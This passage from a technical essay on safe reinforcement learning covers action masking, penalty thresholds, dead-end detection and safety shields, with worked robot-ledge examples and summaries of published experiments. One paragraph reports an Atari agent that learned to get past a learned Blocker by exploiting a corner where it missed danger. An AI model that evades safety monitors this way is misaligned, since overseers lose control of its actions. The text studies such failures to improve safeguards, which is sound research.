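With substitution, the designer also has to decide what the learner should record. Suppose the robot chooses the ledge, the program makes it walk instead, and it earns 10. If the learner credits the 10 to the ledge, it will rate the ledge as highly as walking. This does no harm while the mask is in place, but could be disastrous once the mask is removed. If the learner credits the 10 to walking, the record is correct, but the learner's estimate for the ledge never changes.

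A third option is to credit the ledge with 10 minus a small penalty. Any penalty makes the ledge look worse than walking, because the two choices otherwise have the same result. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, adding such a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions.

### How low the penalty reward must be

With a self-loop, a small penalty may not be enough. Let c be the reward that the agent receives for choosing a blocked action in state s. If it chooses the blocked action once and then acts optimally, its return is c + γV*(s). If it acts optimally from the start, its return is V*(s). The blocked action therefore looks worse only if

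c + γV*(s) < V*(s), or c < (1 − γ)V*(s)

Choosing the blocked action forever gives c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). This is below V*(s) under exactly the same condition.

Suppose the robot faces a long trip, with V*(s) = −50 and γ = 0.9. The penalty reward then has to be below −5. If it is only −1, choosing the blocked ledge forever is worth −10, which is better than −50. The robot therefore learns to keep choosing the ledge, and because Algorithm 3 blocks that choice every time, the robot never falls but also never leaves. Abel and colleagues specify a low reward and use an extreme one to block catastrophes, but they give no general threshold.

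If the condition holds for every blocked action, V* still satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the task as the agent sees it. That equation has only one solution, so blocking doesn't change the agent's best policies.

The designer does not know V*, but the pruning test already gives her a lower bound on it, Lmax(s), so any c below (1 − γ)Lmax(s) is low enough. If Lmax(s) is −60 in the example, she can choose any c below −6.

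An agent that is still learning may prefer the blocked action for a while. With c = −7, choosing it forever is worth −70. If the agent's current policy earns −80, the blocked action looks better until the policy improves. The designer can avoid this by setting c below the smallest reward in the task, so that every other policy earns more than choosing the blocked action forever.

Some learners change the penalty before using it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used a learner that converts every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty of −1,000 would become −1, the same as any other negative reward.

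### Why the learning update needs the mask too

A mask that acts only when the agent chooses an action can leave errors in its value estimates. Suppose action a in state s gives a reward r and leads to state s′. Q-learning then moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards

r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)

The maximum normally includes every action in s′, even those the agent can never execute.

Suppose the learner starts with an optimistic estimate of 20 for every action at the ravine. It learns that walking round is worth 10, but its estimate for the ledge stays at 20 because the mask prevents the trial that would correct it. One step earlier, the robot can either go to the ravine or take a road worth 12. If γ is 0.9 and the step to the ravine has no reward, going there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the update uses the ledge's estimate and moves the value towards 0.9 × 20 = 18. The robot therefore goes to the ravine,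 walks round and loses 3 on every trip. More experience will not correct the error, which spreads to earlier states and shrinks by only a tenth with each step.

The designer can fix this by taking the maximum over unpruned actions only. Krasowski and colleagues describe this change for deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q*. The agent must also exclude pruned actions when it picks the action with the highest estimate, not just when it explores.

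Alternatively, the learner can clip every estimate into its bounds, raising any value below L(s,a) to L(s,a) and lowering any value above U(s,a) to U(s,a). If the ledge is worth between −52 and −4, clipping lowers its estimate from 20 to −4, which removes the distortion. Clipping works for every pruned action. If the test removed a because U(s,a) < L(s,b), the clipped estimate of a is at most U(s,a) and that of b is at least L(s,b), so the estimate of a is always below that of b and can never be the maximum.

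Clipping also corrects optimistic estimates of actions that were not pruned. Van Hulst and colleagues' agent keeps its estimates within bounds too. But if a bound is wrong, clipping prevents the learner from reaching the correct value, however much data it collects.

With self-loops, Q-learning needs neither change. The agent experiences the blocked action as a penalty followed by the same state, so its estimate of the action's value moves towards c + γV*(s). However, a learner that stores each state separately has to experience these refusals in every state.

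Blocking an action also doesn't test it. If the robot counts blocked attempts when it estimates transition probabilities, its estimates will show that stepping onto the ledge leaves it where it was, and any bounds it computes from those counts will be wrong. The program should exclude blocked and substituted actions from the data it uses for pruning.

### Masks in policy-gradient methods

Many current learners use policy-gradient methods, which choose actions without comparing value estimates. These methods train a neural network to give each action a score, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. An action's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the actions' logits. Training adjusts the network to make actions with good results more likely.

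Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how to mask such a network. The program replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. In their example, four actions have equal logits and so a probability of 0.25 each. Masking the third action gives the others a probability of one third each. Suppose the agent then takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The training step depends on which probabilities the program uses:

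| Change in the logit of | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (masked) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update with masked probabilities | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Update with original probabilities | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The update with masked probabilities is correct for the policy the agent follows. Huang and Ontañón prove this by noting that the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies. The update with unmasked probabilities corresponds to a policy that could have chosen the masked action.

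Replacing a forbidden action's logit with a finite number keeps the action unlikely only while the other logits stay well above that number. With a replacement of −20 and other logits near zero, the forbidden action has a probability of a few in a billion at most. But if training lowers every other logit to −15, it becomes about 0.7% as likely as each of the others. Setting its probability to exactly zero avoids this problem.

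Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. Many commands are invalid, such as those that refer to an empty square. A randomly chosen square contains a usable unit 12.5% of the time on the smallest map, but only 0.35% of the time on the largest. They ran each method four times and counted a return above 40 as solving the task. The table shows the average returns at the end of training.

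| Map | Mask in choice and update | Mask in choice only | Best penalty for invalid commands, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 59.6 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 38.5 | 0.5 |

Masking actions only during selection worked surprisingly well, but the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that also applied the mask during the update.

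Penalizing invalid commands enough to make them worse than useful work does not guarantee that agents will learn successfully. Even a small penalty is enough in this game, because useful work earns positive rewards. On larger maps, however, agents made so many invalid attempts that they hardly ever found a reward. Increasing the penalty did not help. With a penalty of −1, agents stopped issuing invalid commands but earned nothing, even on the smallest map.

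*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with learning from forbidden attempts. A network uses the same parameters in many states, so lowering the probability of an action in one state can also lower it in others. For example, a robot repeatedly penalized at crumbling ledges may become unlikely to step onto a sound bridge it has not yet reached.

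Their theorem describes a simplified network whose features stay fixed. It assumes that the action is worse than some allowed action in every state the agent has visited, and that a new state resembles those states. The action's probability in the new state is then at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the downward pushes that carry over from the visited states. With 43 actions, the starting probability is about 2.3%, and a K of 5.5 lowers it to at most 0.01%.

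The effect was just as strong in Craftax, a game where the agent can descend to the next level only at a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames, which kept the agent from reaching deeper levels. A mask prevented the drop because it stopped forbidden actions from contributing to the update. This is a good reason to prefer a mask to a penalty when an action is pruned in some states but needed in others.

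### Continuous actions

There are infinitely many possible steering angles or motor forces, so the designer cannot test each one. She can prune a whole range if she knows how fast an action's value can change as the angle or force changes. For example, if the upper bound for driving straight ahead is −4, another action guarantees 10, and changing the angle by one degree changes the value by at most 2, then every angle less than 7 degrees from straight ahead is worth less than −4 + 2 × 7 = 10, and the test prunes all of them.

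Now suppose that a different vehicle can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and that only angles between −10 and 10 survive. If the learner asks for 15 degrees, the program has several options:

| Method | Angle executed |
|---|---|
| Substitute a fixed fallback of 0 | 0 |
| Project onto the nearest surviving angle | 10 |
| Rescale the full range to the surviving range | 5 |

Projection replaces each forbidden action with the closest allowed one, which lies at the edge of the surviving range. With value bounds, actions at that edge are nearly bad enough to prune, and the agent may spend much of its time on them. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small numerical errors could leave the projection program without a solution, so it needs a fallback.

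Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling as a mask for continuous actions. Rescaling also changes requests that were already allowed, so a request for 6 degrees becomes 2. Their version requires the allowed range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. It would fail for a vehicle with an obstacle straight ahead, because the allowed angles lie on either side of a forbidden centre. Random substitution still works here if the program can draw from both sides.

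### Experiments on harm and learning speed

The masking experiments described here show whether blocking works when the program or person already knows which actions to block. None of them used value bounds to prune actions.

| Experiment | Basis for blocking | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, Catcher | Programmed speed limit | Return, including penalties for speeding |
| Abel and colleagues, Taxi | Known rule of the task | Learning speed |
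| Saunders and colleagues | Human judgement, then a trained classifier | Catastrophes and return |
| Huang and Ontañón | Rules of the game | Return, learning speed and invalid commands |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Calculation of which states the system could reach | Safety violations, return and interventions |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Rules of the game | Return, learning speed and action probabilities |

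The fivefold difference in total return between the unprotected and protected agents in Catcher comes from 16 runs with one policy-gradient algorithm. Abel and colleagues did not report how often the unprotected agent broke the limit. The difference also depends on the penalty they chose for speeding, and a larger penalty would have made it look larger. The unexpected self-loops did not seem to interfere with the protected agent's learning.

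The Taxi experiment had no catastrophic actions. A taxi had to collect one passenger on a 10-by-10 grid and deliver them to a given square. The program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger elsewhere, returning the same state with a reward of −0.01. Blocking improved the total reward of both Q-learning and R-max within the allotted episodes, and R-max almost solved the task after a few episodes. A reward of −0.01 is low enough wherever V* is zero or positive. But if γ were 0.95, it would be too high in any state where V* is below −0.2.

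Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms ten times each on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a four-rotor drone. They calculated a set of states from which a controller could always keep the system safe despite limited disturbances, and they blocked actions that might leave this set. All protected agents avoided violations, whereas unprotected agents kept committing them even after their learning levelled off. Substitution earned more reward on average than projection or masking. The safety result follows from the calculation, provided the model covers everything the real system can do. The ranking of the methods is less certain because both tasks are small.

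In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers watched agents play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked actions that would have caused an outcome they had declared catastrophic, such as the paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions and take over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, the program replaced each blocked action with a safe one. In Road Runner, it penalized the agent and made it choose again.

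Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without protection, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it, and they still played well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, protection cut the rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means about 100 deaths per million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed because the agent learned to get past it. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. After 16 million frames, it discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without a Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.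 A learner that gets more reward by getting past a mask like this will keep searching for its errors, so testing the mask on ordinary situations is not enough.

The program for Road Runner also never blocked the action that the Blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic. This ensured that the agent always had an available action, but it could allow a dangerous one. With valid value bounds, this exception is unnecessary because the action with the highest lower bound is never pruned.

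Human blocking takes a lot of time. In Pong, a person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes therefore took

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A Blocker is harder to train when the agent is already fairly safe, because the agent produces so few examples of danger.

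### Removing the mask after training

A designer may want to remove the mask after training, perhaps because a simulator can determine which actions to block but a real robot cannot. However, an agent that always trained with the mask may not have learned to avoid the blocked actions. The correct policy-gradient update does not directly change a masked logit, so the network gets no direct signal that the action is bad.

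When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. They concluded that the agents could still behave usefully to some extent. The number of invalid commands matters more for safety. On the largest map, the agents tried to use a non-existent unit about 150 times per game of at most 200 steps. Such commands do nothing in this game, but an agent that relied on a mask to block dangerous actions could do great harm without it.

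Zabounidis and colleagues found a more severe collapse in Craftax, where the return of an agent trained with a mask fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the correct mask. They describe this as removing the mask, but their results table lists the score under predicted masks, which this agent had not learned to produce, so it is unclear whether the agent played with no mask or a meaningless one. A meaningless mask may explain part of the difference from the earlier study.

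The proposed solution is to train the network to predict which actions are allowed while the true mask is in place. The agent scored 43.2 with its own predictions as the mask and 48.8 with the true mask, while an agent trained without any mask scored 43.9. The predictions were 99% accurate, but that isn't enough to rule out a catastrophe. The training also weights errors by how much they change the policy, not by how much harm they would do. A designer who prunes with value bounds could train a predictor in the same way, but the agent would then depend on the predictor's accuracy instead of the bounds.

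Agents trained with penalties still need the mask. Saunders and colleagues trained agents while a person blocked catastrophes, then stopped the blocking but kept large penalties. The agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty exceeded the best return the agent could achieve, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still in place:

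| Agent | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|
| Still learning, chooses at random from its policy | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always takes its most likely action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, chooses at random from its policy | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, always takes its most likely action | 0 |

The main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that avoids an action no longer sees its bad results, so later training can make the agent forget to avoid it. The mask therefore has to stay in place for as long as such an agent continues to learn.

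## When the optimal action is dangerous

A mask blocks only the actions the designer has pruned, and the pruning test never removes an optimal action, however dangerous. At p = 0.05, every valid upper bound on the ledge is at least 14 and every valid lower bound on walking round is at most 10, so no amount of inspection can make the test remove the ledge.

Better information can even increase the danger, because the test then removes walking instead. The robot can only cross, so it falls on 5% of its trips, compared with 2.5% if it chose between the two routes at random.

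An optimal action can be dangerous for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The reward function may penalize the harm too little, a high average return may include a rare disaster, or the action may be optimal only for an agent with the skill to act well afterward.

### A reward that understates the harm

Suppose a fall returns −F instead of −100. The ledge is suboptimal if

20(1 − p) − pF < 10, or F > 10/p − 20

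At p = 0.05, a fall has to cost more than 180 before any valid bound can remove the ledge. The required cost rises quickly as falls become rarer:

| Chance of a fall, p | Cost above which the ledge is suboptimal |
|---|---|
| 1/12 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 980 |
| 0.001 | 9,980 |

Perhaps the designer chose −100 because it covers repairing the robot, but forgot that people pass below the ledge. If the correct reward for a fall is −500, crossing is worth −6, yet the test still removes walking. The agent's data cannot reveal this mistake, because the average return settles at 14, as predicted. If the designer had misjudged p instead, the returns would eventually contradict the estimate.

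Discounting can also shrink the effect of a penalty that the designer set correctly. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 500 steps later subtracts only 6.6 from the return.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) compares two ways to assign costs to dead ends, which are states from which the agent cannot reach its goal. The first is to add a finite penalty D for entering a dead end, but this can make a state with some chance of success look worse than certain failure. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The state's total expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which exceeds the penalty D for certain failure. The second is to cap the cost of every state at D, which removes this anomaly.

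The other option is an infinite penalty, which makes the ledge worth minus infinity at any p above zero, even one in a billion. If the path round the ravine also has a tiny risk of a rockslide, it is worth minus infinity too, and expected return no longer distinguishes the routes. The paper therefore ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

### An average that hides rare disasters

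Even when every outcome is assigned the right return, the test depends only on the average. Suppose crossing a second ledge normally returns 20 but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a rockslide onto a village, with a return of −119,980. Its expected return is 14, the same as that of the first ledge at p = 0.05, so the test gives the same result for both. A robot that crossed the second ledge 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of causing no rockslide and reporting an average return of exactly 20.

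If a designer dislikes the second ledge more and can rank every outcome, a defender of expected return could fairly reply that she has set the penalty for a rockslide too low. That reply does not help if she wants to limit how often something happens. Suppose she allows a fall on at most 1% of trips. At p = 0.05, the best policy within that limit crosses on one trip in five and walks on the others, for an average return of 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8. No penalty for a fall makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The robot does best by always crossing if the penalty is below 180 and by always walking if it is above 180. At exactly 180, every mixture is equally good.

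### An action that needs skill afterwards

Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. A learning agent doesn't act optimally, so its return after taking a can be far lower.

Suppose the ledge has ten steps, each with two footholds, one of which gives way. A mountain guide who knows the good footholds always gets across. The value of a known policy is a valid lower bound, so stepping onto the ledge is provably worth at least 20. The test then removes walking, which is worth 10, so a robot that doesn't know the footholds steps onto the ledge. If it picks them at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting across.

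Even after learning every foothold, a robot that explores with ε at 10% picks the wrong one on 5% of its steps. It has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting across, and its average return is −28. The bound of 20 is correct, but it applies to the guide's crossing rather than the exploring robot's.

If the engineer also had tight bounds for each foothold, the test would remove the bad ones and the robot would cross as safely as the guide. The danger arises because the bounds are tight at the start of the ledge but loose further along. A designer who takes lower bounds from an expert should therefore keep the safe alternative available until the agent can do what the expert does.

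### Pruning on a separate measure of harm

The designer can instead measure harm separately from reward and set a limit on it. With a limit of 1% on the chance of a fall, this harm test gives very different results from the return test:

| Action | Expected return | Chance of a fall | Return test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, p = 0.05 | 14 | 5% | Keeps | Removes |
| Walking round | 10 | 0 | Removes | Keeps |
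| Waiting | 0 | 0 | Removes | Keeps |
| Crossing another ledge, p = 0.3 | −16 | 30% | Removes | Removes |

The table assumes that the designer knows every value exactly. The return test also makes the opposite error here by removing two harmless actions that a cautious robot would need as alternatives.

A designer who has only bounds on the harm must decide how to treat doubtful actions. A permissive rule removes an action only once its lower bound exceeds the limit, while a strict rule allows an action only once its upper bound is below the limit. Suppose p for the ledge lies between 0.001 and 0.3, and the limit is between those values. The permissive rule lets the robot cross the ledge, so only the strict rule, which blocks it, protects the robot on its first crossing.

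Castellano and colleagues give their agent a damage signal that is independent of the rewards, so a large reward cannot make an unsafe action acceptable.

### Working backwards from harm

Like Castellano and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues also count an action as unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe action. They use a backward recursion for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Each action has an expected cost between 0 and 1, and the designer sets a limit τ. In the last step, an action is safe if its cost is at most τ. In every earlier step, it is safe if

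- its own cost is at most τ, and
- every next state it can lead to has at least one safe action.

Suppose the cost is the chance of an injury and τ is 0.1. The program starts at the bottom of this list and works up:

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Step onto the ledge | 0 | Unsafe, because the middle of the ledge has no safe action |
| Start | Take the path | 0 | Safe |
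| Middle of the ledge | Go on | 0.3 | Unsafe |
| Middle of the ledge | Turn back | 0.4 | Unsafe |
| Halfway along the path | Go on | 0 | Safe |

Under the recursion, an action is unsafe if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state without a safe action. But the recursion limits only the cost of each step, so the risk can add up. With τ = 0.05, a robot could take 20 safe actions in a row, each with a 5% chance of an injury, and have a 64% chance of at least one. To limit the risk of the whole trip, the designer has to set τ with the number of steps in mind.

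### What it costs to rule out unsafe actions

An agent that doesn't know the costs or transitions has to learn which actions are safe. SVAE, the algorithm Zuo and colleagues propose, follows the permissive rule. It keeps an action until the lower bound on its cost exceeds τ, or until the agent has seen it lead to a state with no possibly safe actions left. With high probability it never removes a safe action, but it tries unsafe ones until it has enough evidence to remove them.

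The number of trials depends on what makes the action unsafe. If its own cost is above the limit, Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty of ruling it out by

κ(s,a) = 1/(c(s,a) − τ)²

where c(s,a) is the expected cost. The inverse square is familiar from return-based elimination, but the gap is now between a cost and a limit. If the action is unsafe only because of where it leads, then

κ(s,a) = min κ(s′)/P(s′|s,a)

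The minimum is over the possible next states that have no safe action, and κ(s′) is the sum of the difficulties of all the actions in s′. The agent has to reach s′ and then rule out every action there.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state with two actions, each with a cost 0.2 above the limit. Each of the two has a difficulty κ of 1/0.2² = 25, so the state has a difficulty of 50 and the original action has a difficulty of 50/0.1 = 500. The identification complexity of the whole task, C, is the sum of κ over all unsafe actions the agent could encounter while following a safe policy. It does not depend on the rewards.

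No elimination rule can avoid this cost in general. Consider a rule that removes an unsafe action with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If lowering one of the costs that condemn the action would make it safe, the rule must remove it with a probability of at most δ in that altered task. For a family of tree-shaped tasks, Zuo and colleagues prove that such a rule must take the unsafe action at least

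(κ(s,a)/32) ln(1/(2δ))

times on average. The two tasks differ only in one cost at the end of a branch, so only observations of that cost can tell them apart. If the cost is Δ above the limit in one task and Δ below it in the other, one observation provides at most 16Δ² units of information, and the rule needs at least ½ ln(1/(2δ)) units. Dividing gives the necessary observations at that point. Dividing again by the chance of reaching it gives the necessary trials of the original action, and the trials for different branches add up.

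With κ = 500 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 36 trials. The proof covers costs of 0 or 1, a limit of ½ and gaps of at most ¼, and its constant may be far from the true minimum. But each of these trials is an action that the designer defines as unsafe, so a better algorithm cannot eliminate unsafe actions from the learning phase in such tasks.

SVAE's guarantee therefore limits violations but does not rule them out. Zuo and colleagues count only the amounts by which expected costs exceed τ, so a low cost at one step cannot cancel a high one at another. If τ is 0.6 and two actions cost 0.8 and 0.2, the violation is 0.2 although the average cost is 0.5. Over K episodes, the total violation grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed term, so four times as many episodes can double the total while halving the average per episode. If every cost above the limit exceeds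 it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows at most as a power of log K. Zuo and colleagues note that earlier work with zero violations assumed that the agent already knew a safe set of actions and which transitions were possible.

They also bound the regret against the best safe policy. One term depends on how much returns vary under safe policies, and another on C. A lower bound of the same form shows that both terms matter, so regret can be high even when every safe policy has a fixed return. Safety constraints can also make learning easier, because forbidding an action may remove a source of randomness.

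One of their experiments shows the conflict between return and safety very clearly. At the start, a safe action returned 0.4 and an unsafe one returned 0.5. The unsafe action cost little itself but sometimes led to a state with no safe action. The return test, given exact values, would have removed the safe action. SVAE ran for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs for each setting:

| Chance of reaching the bad state | Excess cost there | C | Average trials of the unsafe action | Average total violation |
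|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 125 | 117 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 932 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 111 | 127 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 21.4 |

When the bad state was rarer, the agent took the unsafe action more often, but the total violation stayed the same because it needed the same number of visits to the bad state. When the excess cost was smaller, the agent needed so many more visits that the total violation rose. In every run, SVAE eventually removed the unsafe action and never took it again.

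These counts are lower than the theory requires. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin on cost estimates by 0.17 in this experiment, and the required number of observations scales with the square of that factor. With the margin from the proof, the agent would have needed roughly 35 times as many observations. For the rarest bad state, that is over 30,000 trials of the unsafe action, more than the whole run contained.

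Another experiment tested the recursion. One branch had two unsafe actions three steps down, and one version of the algorithm did not pass this information back to the start. That version entered the branch over 9,900 more times after detecting the danger, and its total violation was 1,994. SVAE never entered the branch again after detecting the danger, and its total violation was 12.

On a 5-by-5 grid with random movement, SVAE's expected violation fell from 0.383 per episode in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500. Its policies in those last episodes earned 10.55 on average, more than the best safe policy's 10.48, because they still sometimes broke the limit. An algorithm without constraints earned 11.21 with a violation of 0.296 per episode. SVAE's violations also made its regret over the whole run negative, so low regret against a safe benchmark is not evidence of safety.

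If SVAE's data suggest that a state has no safe action left, it takes the action with the highest estimated return. A designer who cares about harm might prefer the one with the lowest estimated cost.

### Dead ends

Many tasks have no cost signal until a final disaster, which may come long after the mistake that caused it. A dead end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a condition, called security, that limits how often an exploring agent may take an action that leads to dead ends. They mainly wanted to speed up learning, because agents waste a lot of training in dead ends when rewards are far away.

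Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, restate the condition. If an action leads to a dead end or an immediate bad outcome with a probability of at least λ, the agent may choose it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. To apply this without a list of dead ends, they define a second task with the same states and actions. Its only reward is −1 for a bad outcome, and it has no discounting. Let Q_D*(s,a) be the optimal action value in this task. Then −Q_D*(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after taking a, and any policy π satisfies the security condition if

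π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a)

An action that makes the bad outcome certain has a Q_D* of −1, so its cap is zero and the agent never takes it.

The cap is loose for smaller risks. At p = 0.05, the robot may cross the ledge on up to 95% of its trips. At p = 0.3, it may cross on up to 70%, and so fall on up to 21% of all trips. If walking is harmless, the highest permitted chance of a fall is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 25% at p = 0.5. The condition protects against near-certain disaster, but a designer who wants to limit the chance of a fall to 1% needs a stricter rule.

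The theorem in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* requires at least one action whose Q_D* is not −1, but this does not guarantee that a policy can satisfy the caps on action probabilities. If a state has two actions and each leads to disaster with a probability of at least 80%, each action is capped at a probability of 0.2 or less. The caps then total at most 0.4, while a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

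Q_D*, like Q*, assumes the best possible actions afterwards. On the ten-step ledge it is zero at the start, so the cap allows the robot to step on. But at each later step, the bad foothold has a Q_D* of −1, so the cap forbids it. The cap therefore makes up for the robot's missing skill if the designer knows Q_D* at every step and enforces the cap there.

Judging the ledge by what the current policy would do on it can make a safe state look like a dead end. An untrained agent would fall, so it would be kept off the ledge and never learn the footholds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) criticises an earlier method for making this mistake in some states where the agent has explored little. The paper instead uses the lowest achievable discounted harm, which is zero in a safe state. If disaster follows within H steps of entering a dead end, this harm is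 at least γ^(H−1) there. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, that is 0.39, so any threshold between 0 and 0.39 separates safe states from dead ends. The guarantee relies on a mechanism that corrects the agent's actions, and a learned estimate of the harm can still misclassify either kind of state.

Fatemi and colleagues applied their method to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, on whom it would be unethical to test treatments experimentally. They trained one network to estimate the chance of death and another to estimate whether recovery was still reachable, and used the second to confirm dead ends found by the first. They report that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced their chances of survival, some of them 24 hours before death. The estimates also showed patients deteriorating 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened.

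This shows how a designer can look for actions to avoid without knowing the best one. But nobody observed what would have happened under other treatments, and the records may omit why doctors gave riskier treatments to sicker patients. The method also tends to miss dangers, because deep networks often overestimate values. An overestimate of Q_D* makes an action look safer than it is and raises its cap.

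### Shields and acceptable risk

A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. The designer lists the bad states, and the program computes the states from which the agent can still be sure to avoid them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes the strong properties of this classical kind of shield. An agent that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Both properties hold only if the model is right.

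Classical shields are often too restrictive because they block any action with even a tiny probability of leading to a bad state. They would still block the ledge at p = 0.0001. Many newer shields therefore accept some risk, but limiting that risk is difficult.

A common design, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the risk rises by more than a chosen factor. Suppose a robot faces three ledges in a row, each with a 10% chance of a fall, and it can walk round the first two but not the third. The lowest possible risk is 10%. Crossing either of the first two and then taking the safest route raises the risk to 19%, so a shield that allows the risk to double lets the robot cross both. A robot that crosses all three falls 27.1% of the time, which would exceed a designer's limit of 20% even though the shield allowed each crossing.

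Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of their general kind can guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 1 in every MDP while allowing every safe policy. For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to start at a northern or a southern ravine, the ledge at each is certain to collapse, and the limit on the probability of falling is 50%. A robot that would cross at only one of the ravines meets the limit, but one that would cross at both always falls. A shield in the north has information only about what the robot does there. Blocking the crossing may interfere with a safe policy, but if shields at both ravines allow it, a robot that would cross at both falls every time.

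The shield therefore has to specify in advance where the agent may take risks, for example only in the north. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They build such shields step by step from records of what agents tried to do, and add permissions only between episodes. Granting permissions during an episode can break the limit, because the robot would get permission at whichever ravine it reached. In experiments, their shields allowed noticeably more than the alternatives but needed large records.

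*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget for the probability of a violation. At each step the agent chooses how much of the budget to keep in each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed its current budget. This avoids the problem of the two ravines, because the robot must decide beforehand how to divide its risk between them. The shield also works with a set of models instead of exact probabilities. If the chance of a fall lies between 0.02 and 0.06 and the budget is 0.05, the robot may cross with probability at most 0.05/0.06, or 5/6.

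The set of models comes from sampled transitions and contains the true one with a chosen confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the set. As more data arrive, the set shrinks and the shield becomes less restrictive. In the paper's tests, shields built from single estimates of the probabilities sometimes broke the limit. However, the method starts with data from earlier runs or a simulator. If nobody has sampled the ledge, the set has to include the worst case there, so the shield has to block the ledge.

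Other recent shields don't need the model, but their guarantees are weaker. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of risk. Its safety during training depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely, using safety signals that look one step ahead. In simulated navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was the same. A learned estimate of risk, like a learned estimate of return, leaves open how large its worst error is.

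### Setting a price or a limit

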